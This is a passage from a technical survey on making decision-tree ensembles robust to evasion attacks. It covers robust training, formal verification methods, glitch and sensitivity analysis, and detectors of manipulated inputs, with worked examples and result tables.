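The limit on worst-case accuracy depends on how the conflicts overlap as well as how many there are, because one record can be part of several. Suppose that a single feature has negatives at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 and positives at 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.1. Records up to 0.2 apart can be moved to the same value, so the positive at 0.55 conflicts with the negatives at 0.4 and 0.5. A threshold at 0.65 misclassifies this positive but classifies the other five records correctly, even under attack. The limit is therefore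 5/6, or 83%, despite the two conflicts.

In general, the records form a graph with an edge between any two that conflict. A matching is a set of edges that have no record in common. If the largest matching has M edges, every model makes at least M errors, one for each pair. The limit for n records is

highest possible adversarial accuracy = 1 − M / n

Edges only connect records of opposite classes, so by König's theorem, removing M well-chosen records eliminates every conflict. Some classifier can therefore reach the limit on these records, though it may need a very complicated boundary. Standard algorithms find the largest matching quickly.

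The limit helps researchers choose a sensible attack strength for an experiment. At ε = 0.1, no model can beat a constant prediction on a dataset of blood donors, so comparing training methods would be pointless. On a dataset of printing faults, the same ε causes no conflicts. Vos and Verwer therefore chose values of ε for which the limit lay between these extremes.

On several datasets, optimal trees with only one or two levels came close to the limit on adversarial accuracy for the training data, which leaves little room for improvement there. GROOT was usually within 5% of the optimal tree's adversarial accuracy and in the worst case reached 87% of it, so greedy training loses little accuracy with trees this small. The comparison is less informative for deep trees, because the solver could rarely prove which deep tree was best.

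### Changing only the labels of the leaves

Greedy robust learners have more trouble with deep trees. At each split, an attacker could move some records to either side, but these learners assign each one to a single side and build the lower tests as if it stayed there. A learner may then label a leaf based on two fraudulent payments it placed there, even though an attacker could push ten legitimate payments into the same leaf.

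Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, correct this after training. They keep all the tests and look for the leaf labels that give the highest adversarial accuracy on the training data. A tree with 32 leaves has about 4.3 billion possible labellings, but the matching method avoids trying them:

1. Connect two records with different labels if both can reach the same leaf.
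2. Find the smallest set of records whose removal eliminates all the connections, and set these records aside.
3. Give each leaf the label of the remaining records that can reach it. They all agree, because any disagreement would be a connection.

The calculation is the same as for the general limit, except that two records now conflict if they can end up in the same leaf, even if they cannot become identical. It gives the best possible labelling for the given tests.

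Adversarial pruning, an older method, removes the conflicting records from the training data and then trains as usual. This often helps little, because ordinary training can still put a threshold right next to the remaining records. On one breast cancer dataset, a single tree had an adversarial accuracy of 61.7% with or without pruning, and 81.0% with relabelling.

Vos and Verwer also relabelled forests of 100 trees. The table shows four of their ten datasets:

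| Dataset | Constant prediction | Ordinary forest, no attack | Ordinary forest, attack | GROOT forest, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 65% | 96.8% → 96.9% | 90.8% → 93.0% | 94.6% → 95.2% |
| Parkinson's disease | 75% | 91.3% → 75.9% | 50.8% → 74.9% | 72.8% → 82.6% |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 66% | 86.8% → 66.3% | 17.3% → 66.3% | 64.8% → 78.1% |
| Wine | 63% | 78.6% → 49.8% | 18.4% → 48.2% | 38.4% → 60.6% |

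Relabelling raised the adversarial accuracy of every forest in the table, but some of the largest gains left forests no more accurate than a constant prediction. On the chemicals, the relabelled ordinary forest scored 66.3% with and without an attack, the same as a constant prediction, so it had apparently stopped using its input. On wine, a constant prediction would have beaten both relabelled forests. GROOT forests gained less from relabelling on the chemicals and the Parkinson's data but ended well above the constant prediction there, so good labels evidently cannot make up for thresholds that run through the middle of the data.

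Training can also use the size of the matching to score every candidate split. Single trees grown this way were about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, but training took more than an hour on 2,000 records.

### Counting errors across the tree while it grows

*Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* introduces a compromise called FPRDT. It grows the tree one split at a time but scores each split by ROCT's measure, the number of errors the whole tree makes under attack.

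To make this fast, FPRDT stores, for each record, the number of leaves within the attacker's reach that predict the wrong class. If a record can reach a wrong leaf elsewhere in the tree, the attacker can get it misclassified however the current leaf is split, so the algorithm counts errors only among the other records. It tries all four ways to label the two new leaves and updates the counts as the threshold moves past each record. Training time therefore grows as n log n, as it does for GROOT.

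FPRDT splits a leaf only if the split reduces the total number of training errors under attack, so the training error under attack never rises as the tree grows. With GROOT and the information-gain method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, it sometimes did. These two methods use worst-case purity scores that place each movable record on one side of a split, while a real attacker can choose among all the leaves within reach. The FPRDT paper proves that minimising worst-case Gini impurity is equivalent to minimising a lower bound on the squared loss under attack, so training can reduce the bound while the real loss grows.

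But the rule can stop a tree's growth too early. In the square with alternating quarters, no first split reduces the number of errors, so FPRDT would stop at the root if the classes were evenly balanced.

The paper compares single trees on 18 datasets, half of them images. FPRDT averaged 78.0% adversarial accuracy, compared with 75.0% for single trees trained by the method of Andriushchenko and Hein, 73.4% for ROCT and 72.3% for GROOT. It was significantly better than GROOT on 15 datasets and never significantly worse. Its average lead over GROOT was 8.4 percentage points on the image datasets and 2.9 points on the others. The comparison with ROCT is weak evidence about the value of searching for the best whole tree, because ROCT was limited to four levels and 30 minutes per tree, while FPRDT had no depth limit.

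FPRDT trees can also be combined into a boosted ensemble with PRAdaBoost, which gives more weight to records that earlier trees fail to protect. PRAdaBoost uses the same per-tree bound as Andriushchenko and Hein's earlier method. The two methods were about equally robust on the 15 datasets where both finished, but PRAdaBoost was about ten times faster. The older method produced no result within 12 hours on the three sets of colour photographs.

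PRAdaBoost averaged 79.2% over all 18 datasets, only 1.2 points more than a single FPRDT tree. Part of the reason may be that the bound favors trees that are robust on their own but does not account for two trees failing under different changes. An attacker who can make only one of those changes cannot fool both trees.

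## Proving that no small change to an input alters a prediction

Verifying a prediction means proving that no reachable combination of leaves gives the wrong answer, whereas an attack succeeds by finding one that does.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attacker can change. It is complete if it also certifies every prediction that no attacker can change. The per-tree bound of Andriushchenko and Hein is sound but not complete, because it may add up the values of leaves that no single input can reach together. The exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues is sound and complete, but it can take more than an hour per record. Most later verifiers start from something like the per-tree bound and improve it by checking which leaves a single input can reach together.

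### Compatible leaves as a graph

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* builds a graph whose nodes are the leaves within the attacker's reach. An edge connects two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. One input can reach every leaf in a combination exactly when the combination is a clique, meaning that an edge connects every pair of its leaves.

This works only because the leaves are boxes with sides parallel to the feature axes. If every two of these boxes overlap, they all have a point in common, which is not always true of circles. On each feature, the interval that starts last begins before any of the others ends, so all the intervals share the values just after that start.

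Suppose that two trees score card payments, and a positive sum means fraud. A stolen card shows 3 cities and 23 transactions. The thief can change the cities by up to 1 and the transactions by up to 5, so the card can show 2 to 4 cities and 18 to 28 transactions. The two trees, A and B, have these leaves:

| Leaf | Condition | Value | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | at most 20 transactions | −2 | yes |
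| A2 | more than 20 transactions, at most 2 cities | +3 | yes |
| A3 | more than 20 transactions, more than 2 cities | +4 | yes |
| B1 | at most 25 transactions, at most 1 city | −4 | no |
| B2 | at most 25 transactions, more than 1 city | +3 | yes |
| B3 | more than 25 transactions | −2 | yes |

The unaltered card reaches A3 and B2, for a sum of 7. The lowest value within reach is −2 in both trees, so the per-tree bound is −4 and cannot rule out an evasion. But A1 and B3 have no edge between them, because no card has both at most 20 and more than 25 transactions. Five cliques remain:

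| | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | +1 | impossible |
| A2 | +6 | +1 |
| A3 | +7 | +2 |

All five sums are positive, so the ensemble recognises the fraud whatever the thief does.

With more trees, the method first lists the cliques of the first two. The overlap of two boxes is again a box, so each clique can take the place of a leaf when the method adds the third tree, and so on. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the paper proves that exact verification takes time of the order of

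min{ n^K, (2Kn)^d }

With 100 trees of eight leaves each and only two features, the first term has 91 digits, while the second is 1,600², or about 2.6 million. With 28 features, both terms are far too large to be useful.

### Stopping before the answer is exact

For realistic ensembles, the method therefore merges the trees in small groups. It lists the cliques within each group, takes the most harmful value from each group, and adds these values up. The resulting bound is like the per-tree bound, except that it doesn't combine incompatible leaves within a group. The next round merges the groups into larger ones. The bound never gets worse between rounds, and it is exact once all the trees are in one group. The method is sound even if it stops early, but it is complete only if it runs to the end, which can take exponential time.

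The experiments used a ten-step binary search to find the largest L∞ change for which the method could certify each prediction. These are averages for ordinary XGBoost ensembles, with the exact program for comparison:

| Dataset | Trees | Maximum depth | True minimum distance | Certified distance | Time, exact program | Time, clique method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
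| ijcnn1 | 60 | 8 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 4.6 s | 0.10 s |
| Spam web pages | 100 | 8 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.40 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.59 s |

The certified distance was between 66% and 99% of the true one. Few rounds of merging were needed, and for a robustly trained HIGGS ensemble, a single round in groups of four trees certified 75% of the true distance. Allowing fractional variables in the exact program gave a much weaker lower bound. On the ordinary HIGGS ensemble, this took 50 minutes and certified a distance of only 0.00035.

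For a robustly trained ensemble that recognises all ten digits, the clique method proved that 78% of the test predictions stay correct under any change of up to 0.2 per pixel. It took 12.6 seconds per image, while the exact program took about 10 minutes.

The perturbation set can be any box, so each feature can have its own limits. For example, a bank could let one field of a payment take any value and hold the others fixed to check whether that field alone can change the prediction.

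### Following a whole box of inputs through the trees

Abstract interpretation is a technique for proving that programs behave correctly. It tracks a whole set of possible inputs through a program at once, using a simplified description of the values they can produce. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) applies the technique to decision trees with a tool called Silva, which describes each set of inputs as a box, meaning a range of values for each feature.

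Silva starts with the box of all permitted inputs and finds the leaves of each tree that this box overlaps. From these it computes a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. It rules a class out if its highest score is below the lowest score of some other class. For example, with score ranges of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third classes can still win. There are then three possible outcomes:

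- If only the original class remains, no input in the box changes the prediction.
- If the original class is no longer among those remaining, every input in the box is an evasion.
- Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and examines each piece separately.

In the card example, sums in the first box can range from −4 to 7, and this range doesn't rule out a change in the prediction. Splitting the box along the leaves of tree A gives three pieces, with lowest sums of 1, 1 and 2. These are all positive, which proves that the prediction is the same throughout the box.

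After the last tree, each remaining piece lies within a single leaf of every tree, so no approximation is left. Ranzato and Zanella proved that Silva is sound and complete if every test uses one feature and the perturbation set is a box. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains that a user can also set a time limit, after which Silva returns the labels it has not ruled out. This answer is still sound but may be inconclusive.

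The tests on MNIST used all 10,000 test images and let each pixel change by one brightness step out of 255. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees, each with ten levels, was correct and robust on 93.0% of the images, and Silva took 147 seconds to verify all of them. VoTE, an older tool that also divides the input space into boxes, took 974 seconds on an ensemble of the same size. With 150 trees, Silva took 2.6 hours and left about 0.8% of the images undecided, while VoTE did not finish within 7 hours.

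Random forests were far less stable than the boosted ensembles. A forest of 50 trees with up to 25 levels had an accuracy of 96.5%, but only about 43% of its predictions withstood this one-step change, which no person would notice. The forests and the boosted ensembles came from different software libraries, so part of the gap may be due to how each library places its thresholds.

The average time per record can be low even when a few records take much longer. One test used an ensemble of 25 boosted trees, each with seven levels, on measurements of electric motor currents. With changes of up to 0.01 per feature, Silva settled 99.8% of the test records within 30 seconds each, but the hardest record took about 23 minutes.

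The restriction to boxes matters more in security applications. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) argues that an L∞ attacker does not adequately represent realistic threats. Its method translates the tree and the attacker's permitted changes into a small program and analyses that program. This allows more flexible descriptions of the attacker, but *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the method is not complete for ensembles, unlike Silva and VoTE.

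### A search with two bounds

Veritas, the search that Cascioli and colleagues used as a fast attack, can also verify predictions. Devos, Meert and Davis designed it in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) to find the input within given limits that produces the ensemble's highest output. If that output is below zero, no change within those limits alters a negative prediction.

The search builds up combinations of compatible leaves, one tree at a time. It gives each partial combination s an optimistic estimate:

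f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, h(s) adds the highest value among the leaves that still overlap all the chosen ones. Veritas always extends the combination with the highest estimate, g(s) + h(s). This estimate can be too high but never too low, so the first combination Veritas completes has the highest possible sum.

The highest estimate is an upper bound on the output throughout the search. If it drops below zero, Veritas can certify the prediction without completing any combination. Devos and colleagues also wanted a lower bound, which requires an actual input. To find an input early, they multiply h(s) by a weight below 1. This favours combinations that already include many trees, so the search soon completes one, though perhaps not the best. Veritas then raises the weight step by step. Any input it finds with an output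 above zero is an evasion.

The two bounds meet if the search has enough time and memory, so Veritas is sound and, in principle, complete. In practice, it may stop with one bound on each side of zero, without determining whether a small change can alter the prediction.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on an MNIST model with 50 trees of five levels. They computed 12,600 bounds, allowing up to 10 seconds for each. Veritas always produced the tighter bound, and in 59% of cases it reached the clique method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. It certified a larger distance in 15.5% of the searches and the same distance in the rest. In 99% of cases, it could prove that its distance was the best possible.

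Harder tests let the inputs vary over much larger regions and used ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with three to eight levels. Within 30 seconds, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method. The gap between each method's bounds widened as the ensembles grew larger and deeper.

### More than two classes

With several classes, verifiers usually compare two classes at a time. If the model classifies an image as a 7, a verifier checks whether the attacker can raise the score of 1 above that of 7, then repeats the check for each other digit. This is enough to decide whether the prediction can change, since it changes when any other digit scores higher than 7.

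It fails for a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one particular class. That class must beat all the others on the same input. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, show the problem with a forest of three trees that predicts one of three classes from age, height and body mass index. For two people aged 32 with an index of 20, the trees give these totals:

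| Height | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 15 | 6 | 18 | Class 2 |
| 201 | 16 | 20 | 8 | Class 1 |

Class 0 beats class 1 only at heights below 200 and class 2 only at heights of 200 or more, so no input receives class 0. A verifier that checks one pair at a time would still report that an attacker can obtain class 0, because it beats class 1 on the first input and class 2 on the second. This error makes a model look more vulnerable than it is. Certificates from the pairwise method remain valid, because the target class cannot win if even one comparison has no solution.

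The multi-class version of Veritas considers all the classes together. For each partial combination, it takes the highest reachable score for the target class and subtracts the largest of the other classes' lowest reachable scores. This estimate is again never too low, so the search finds the right answer given enough time. Devos and colleagues found that the pairwise method gave wrong results in 7% to 30% of cases on benchmark datasets.

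### Ensembles designed for fast verification

These methods all accept an ensemble as it is, so their worst case remains exponential. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* changes the ensemble instead. In a large-spread ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be far apart. If the attacker can change a feature by at most ε, any two such thresholds v and v′ must satisfy

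|v − v′| > 2ε

If two trees test the same feature at thresholds more than 2ε apart, no record can lie within ε of both thresholds. With ε = 0.1, for example, one tree might test a feature at 0.40 and another at 0.65. An attacker can push a record at 0.5 across the first threshold and a record at 0.6 across the second, but cannot push any single record across both.

Each feature of a given record can therefore affect at most one tree. An L∞ attacker can combine the most harmful changes against each tree, because those changes involve different features. The lowest outputs of the separate trees now add up to the ensemble's true worst case, so the per-tree bound is exact and verifying the ensemble is no longer difficult.

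For a forest whose trees vote, a verifier can also handle a limit on the total change to the input. Suppose that five trees all vote correctly, and that the smallest changes that fool them have L1 sizes of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.10. The attacker needs three wrong votes, and the three smallest changes add up to 0.13. If the attacker may change the input by only 0.1, the prediction is safe. The verifier has to examine each tree once and sort the sizes, so the time grows polynomially with the size of the forest.

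Boosted trees are harder to verify because their leaf values differ. An attacker who can change the input only by a limited total amount must choose which trees to attack, since a small change may barely move the sum of the trees' outputs. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) expresses this as an optimisation problem and gives efficient ways to solve it in practical cases.

The spacing rule limits how many trees can use a feature. With ε = 0.1, at most five trees can test a feature that runs from 0 to 1. An ensemble with 20 such features could then have at most 100 trees, even if each tree tested only one feature. The limit is much less restrictive for images, which have hundreds of features, or for very small ε. The 2023 method obtains a large-spread ensemble by training an ordinary one and pruning it. In experiments on public datasets, pruning reduced accuracy by a limited amount,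 and the pruned ensembles were usually more robust than the originals.

### Smoothing an ensemble of stumps

Smoothing also changes the model to make proofs easier. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and predicts the class that the original model would choose most often. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so it cannot greatly change how often each class wins. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has probability p > 0.5, the prediction holds for every L2 change smaller than

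r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.32.

For most models, p can only be estimated from many random samples, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by computing p exactly. Each stump tests one feature, and the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others. The method can therefore compute the distribution of each feature's contribution to the output and combine these distributions one feature at a time. The resulting certificates hold with certainty and can cover numerical and categorical features together.

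The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, whose accuracy may differ from the original's. It also requires the trees to be stumps, because a deeper tree tests several features together, so its output can't be split into a separate contribution from each feature.

### Records outside the test set

A certificate covers one record and the permitted changes to it, so a new record may still be vulnerable even if a verifier certifies 90% of a test set. An operator could verify each record on arrival. If the distance limit is symmetric, this would also help against records that an attacker has already altered, because the original of a certified altered record lies within the certified distance and must have the same prediction. But verification can take seconds or minutes per record, and the operator still has to decide what to do with records that fail.

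*Beyond Robustness* (2021) proposes a stricter measure, resilience, which requires a prediction to be robust at every nearby record that the test set might have contained instead. Suppose that a tree checks whether a card has at most 20 transactions, and the attacker can change the number by up to 2. The prediction for a card with 18 transactions is robust because the attacker can raise the number only to 20, but the prediction for a card with 19 is not, because the attacker can raise it to 21. If the test set could have contained the second card instead of the first, the prediction for the first is robust but not resilient.

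To verify resilience, the method looks for regions of the input space where no permitted attack changes the prediction. This search does not use any test records. In this example, the regions are cards with at most 18 transactions and cards with more than 22. A test record is resilient if its whole neighbourhood lies in such a region. The analysis is sound, so it never labels a vulnerable region as stable.

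When neighbourhoods and attacks use the same distance, resilience amounts to robustness with a larger ε. The difference between the two properties matters more when an attacker can change only a few features but ordinary customers differ in all of them. Resilience still covers only the neighbourhoods of the test records, so it gives no guarantee for a customer unlike any of them.

### Predictions that flip and flip back

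A verifier can also search the whole input space, but robustness is then the wrong property to check. Any model that gives more than one answer has a decision boundary, and records close to it are never robust. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead look for places where the output changes and then changes back. For example, a university's admissions model is probably faulty if it rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts an otherwise identical applicant with 8.65.

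They define a glitch as three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, in increasing order, with an output at x that is either higher or lower than at both of the others. Its magnitude is

min{ |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| } / |x⁺ − x⁻|

so a large jump over a short distance counts most. Two stumps are enough to produce one. The pair with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 from the earlier worst-case example has a sum of 0 at 0.39, 2 at 0.5 and 0 again at 0.6. The magnitude is 2 / 0.21, or about 9.5.

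Chandra and colleagues tested whether glitches identify errors better than robustness violations do. In an ensemble trained on the ijcnn1 data, they found 258 robustness violations near 2,200 test records. In 35 cases, nearby training records had different labels, so a boundary was expected there. In 137 cases, the nearby training records all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few to tell. On six of the ten models compared, more than 85% of the violations were in places where a boundary was expected. Glitches were much rarer than violations on most models, and the ijcnn1 ensemble had 34 near the same test records.

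Finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. The search tool, Vikriti, extends the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues by using three copies of its variables, one for each input. It found glitches in almost every model, and in the ijcnn1 ensemble it found them in 12 of the 22 features. It handled many ensembles with up to 1,000 trees and hundreds of features, but after 5,000 seconds it still had not established which glitch was largest in several models.

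One glitch was in a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. As a measure of irregularity in the cell outlines rose slightly, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. But a search over all possible inputs can also find glitches at combinations of values that no patient has. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches occur where training data is scarce, though they have not tested this.

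### Counting the sensitive regions

A single glitch or vulnerable input doesn't show how common the problem is. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, therefore count the cells of the grid that the ensemble's thresholds create. The user chooses a set of features, such as age or sex, a number of steps d and an output gap G. A cell is sensitive if another cell meets three conditions:

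- It has the same position on all features outside the chosen set.
- At most d thresholds on the chosen features separate the two cells.
- The ensemble's outputs in the two cells differ by more than G.

The example has two features with two thresholds each, which makes nine cells. With d = 1 and G = 80, exactly two cells are sensitive. They lie on opposite sides of one threshold on the chosen feature, and their outputs are 70 and −15.

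A real ensemble has far too many cells to check one by one. The tool XCount divides the task by the possible positions on the chosen features and represents each part as a compact diagram. It then uses random sampling to estimate the total without counting any cell twice. The user sets the precision, and in the experiments the estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

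The experiments covered 3,194 counting problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with three to six levels. XCount solved 1,552 of them within 30 minutes each, more than twice as many as the best general-purpose counter. It solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds, so it is still unreliable on large ensembles.

Naik and colleagues also counted sensitive cells in models of the census data trained with different penalties on complexity. Stronger penalties reduced the count but barely affected predictive performance. A developer could use such counts to choose between equally accurate models.

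They suggest that a regulator might allow sensitivity in at most 1% of the input space. This is a share of cells rather than people, and most records may fall into a few cells while many other cells match no one. The number of steps d also doesn't measure distance, because two neighbouring thresholds on age may be a month or 20 years apart.

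## Detecting manipulated inputs and limiting what each tree sees

Robust training has to account for an attack when choosing the splits. An operator can instead keep the ordinary splits and add protection elsewhere, for example by checking each incoming record for signs of tampering. Such a check can protect a model already in use.

### Unusual combinations of leaves

An ensemble has many possible combinations of leaves, one from each tree, and most of them never occur in the training data. In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues give the example of an XGBoost model for a California housing dataset with eight features and about 20,600 records. With only eight trees of up to five levels, the model has 385,214 possible combinations.

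An evasion attack has to switch enough leaves to flip the prediction. Devos and colleagues suspected that this usually produces a combination unlike those of normal records, even if the altered record itself looks ordinary. Their detector works as follows:

1. Before deployment, store the leaf combination of every training record that the model classifies correctly.
2. For a new record, find the predicted label and the leaf combination.
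3. Compare this combination with each stored one that has the same label, and count the trees in which the leaves differ.
4. Use the smallest count as the record's score, and withhold the prediction if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose five trees send a payment to leaves 2, 4, 1, 3 and 6, and the model classifies it as valid. If the most similar valid payment in the training data reached leaves 2, 4, 5, 3 and 1, the score is 2.

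*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), an earlier version of the work, compared evasions with random changes of the same size to the same number of features. The evasions changed the leaf reached in many more trees. The difference was smaller on data with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use. The later paper also proves that evasions have higher scores on average, but the proof assumes that evasions produce combinations of leaves that are rare among normal records. This assumes most of what needs to be shown, so the case for the detector rests on the experiments.

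### Detection rates and false alarms

For each of eight datasets, Devos and colleagues mixed 2,000 normal records with 2,000 evasions from four attacks, including the leaf search, Veritas and an exact search. For XGBoost, the score separated the evasions from the normal records with a ROC AUC of 0.90 to 1.00.

They compared the detector with two simpler ones. The first flags predictions about which the model is unsure, and the second is the local outlier factor, which looks for unusual feature values. The table gives the average AUC for attacks that leave the model unsure of its wrong answer and for attacks that make it confident:

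| Detector | XGBoost, unsure | XGBoost, confident | GROOT, unsure | GROOT, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf combinations | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An attack that seeks the smallest change to an input stops just past the decision boundary, where the model's uncertainty reveals the attack. An attacker can avoid this by making a slightly larger change, but the input still reaches an unusual combination of leaves across the trees.

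A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of evasions and flags 5% of normal records. If 100 out of 100,000 payments are evasions, the detector catches 95 of them and flags 4,995 normal payments. Half the records in the main experiment were evasions, a far larger share than most operators would see. Devos and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice.

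The check took less than 0.2 milliseconds per record on six of the eight datasets. It takes longer with more trees and more stored combinations, but the detector doesn't need every combination. On a dataset of forest types, keeping a random tenth of them cut the time by 97% and barely affected detection.

### Iceman and the regions where evasions lie

In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani present Iceman (2024), which uses a verifier to find in advance where evasions could lie. Iceman builds on the box-based tool VoTE, which normally stops at the first box with a wrong prediction. Iceman keeps VoTE running and collects all such boxes around the correctly classified records in the training data and a second dataset.

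Iceman stores the boxes as ranges of values for each feature. It measures how far a new record is from these ranges by adding up the importance of the features that lie outside them. For example, if three features have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the third lies outside its range, the distance is 0.2. Iceman flags the record if the distance is below a threshold. (The printed formula adds up the features inside the ranges instead, which contradicts the paper's description of a small distance as suspicious.)

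This step loses some of the verifier's precision. Suppose one box covers 10 to 12 packets with 400 to 500 bytes, and another covers 50 to 60 packets with 4,000 to 5,000 bytes. A record with 11 packets and 4,500 bytes lies in neither box, but each of its values lies in a stored range, so its distance is zero.

Iceman combines the flag with the model's verdict to sort the alerts:

| Model's verdict | Not flagged | Flagged |
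|---|---|---|
| Attack | likely attack, high priority | likely false alarm, low priority |
| Normal traffic | no alert | likely missed attack, high priority |

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two sets of network traffic and two sets of messages from cars. Half the records were evasions, with changes of at most 0.0001 to 0.005 per feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the share of attacks that the system recognised, followed by the share of normal traffic that it wrongly called an attack:

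| Dataset | GROOT | Leaf combinations | Iceman |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 100%, 0% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 0% |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 83%, 11% | 97%, 3% | 99%, 4% |
| HCRL (Hyundai) | 75%, 0% | 96%, 0% | 100%, 2% |
| CIC-IoV-2024 (Ford) | 94%, 89% | 50%, 26% | 100%, 0% |

Iceman was also 5 to 115 times faster than the leaf-combination detector, after a one-off preparation of 33 to 155 minutes. However, the leaf-combination detector was tested with all its stored combinations, and a small sample might have been enough. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani chose both detectors' thresholds to maximise detection performance in these experiments, which an operator without labelled evasions could not do. VoTE, the tool that finds Iceman's boxes, also generated some of the evasions.

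The poor result for leaf combinations on the Ford data may not be typical. In a follow-up, *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani found that the same detector made practically no errors on the same dataset. The forest now had 254 trees instead of 25, which allows many more unusual combinations, but the attacks had changed too.

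With this many trees, the search took 6.3 milliseconds per message on the Ford data and 31.5 milliseconds on data from another car. This is too slow for a fast car network, which can deliver a message every 0.112 milliseconds. The follow-up therefore replaces the search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It is trained on normal leaf combinations, so a large error suggests an evasion. The autoencoder took 0.074 and 0.056 milliseconds per message on the two datasets and was at least 99.8% accurate in every test round.

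Some models may have little need for a detector because few attacks evade them, as with the tree ensembles in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*.

### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these experiments included an attack that tried to fool both the model and the detector at once. The attacks on Iceman targeted the undefended model, and those in the follow-up targeted a substitute model the attacker had trained. The results therefore cover attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

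An attacker who knows the model and has its training data could adapt the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which already has a variable for each leaf. The attacker picks a stored record with the desired label and adds the constraint

sum of the variables for the leaves that this record reaches ≥ M − s

where M is the number of trees and s the detector's threshold. Any solution shares enough leaves with the stored record to pass the check. If there is no solution, the attacker can try the next stored record. Such an evasion may require a larger change than an ordinary one, so the detector could still make attacks harder, but the experiments do not show by how much.

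Attackers could also exploit Iceman by leaving the model's verdict at "attack" and moving the record close to the stored ranges, so that Iceman marks it as a likely false alarm and gives it low priority.

### Giving each tree its own features

A different defence limits how many trees an attacker can influence. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can change up to b features by any amount. They divide the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of roughly equal size and train one tree on each group. Changing b features affects at most b groups, so at least b + 1 trees, a majority, vote as before.

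For example, a fraud detector with 21 features and b = 3 has seven trees, each trained on three features that no other tree uses. A thief who changes three features can affect at most three trees. If all seven trees initially classify the fraud correctly, the thief still loses by at least 4 votes to 3. But if one tree was already wrong, the thief may be able to flip three of the other six and win by 4 votes to 3.

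The guarantee limits how many trees an attacker can affect, but it doesn't ensure that the forest is accurate. Under the strongest attack, the forest is right only if all four unaffected trees are right, which is hard to achieve when each uses only a seventh of the features.

Calzavara and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random groups and combine all the trees. Ten rounds of seven groups give 70 trees, of which an attacker can affect at most 30. The prediction is certain to stay correct if at least 66 of the 70 trees are right before the attack. Fewer may be enough in practice, because changing a feature does not always change a tree's vote.

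The table shows accuracy when the attacker can change zero, one or two features. The forests had about 100 trees for the spam data and 300 for the wine data:

| Forest | Spam: 0, 1, 2 features | Wine: 0, 1, 2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96%, 58%, 18% | 98%, 87%, 15% |
| Random feature subset for each tree | 90%, 82%, 70% | 97%, 92%, 71% |
| 3 groups (b = 1) | 93%, 81%, 34% | 98%, 89%, 51% |
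| 5 groups (b = 2) | 91%, 83%, 72% | 98%, 92%, 71% |
| 11 groups (b = 5) | 86%, 83%, 77% | 95%, 92%, 79% |

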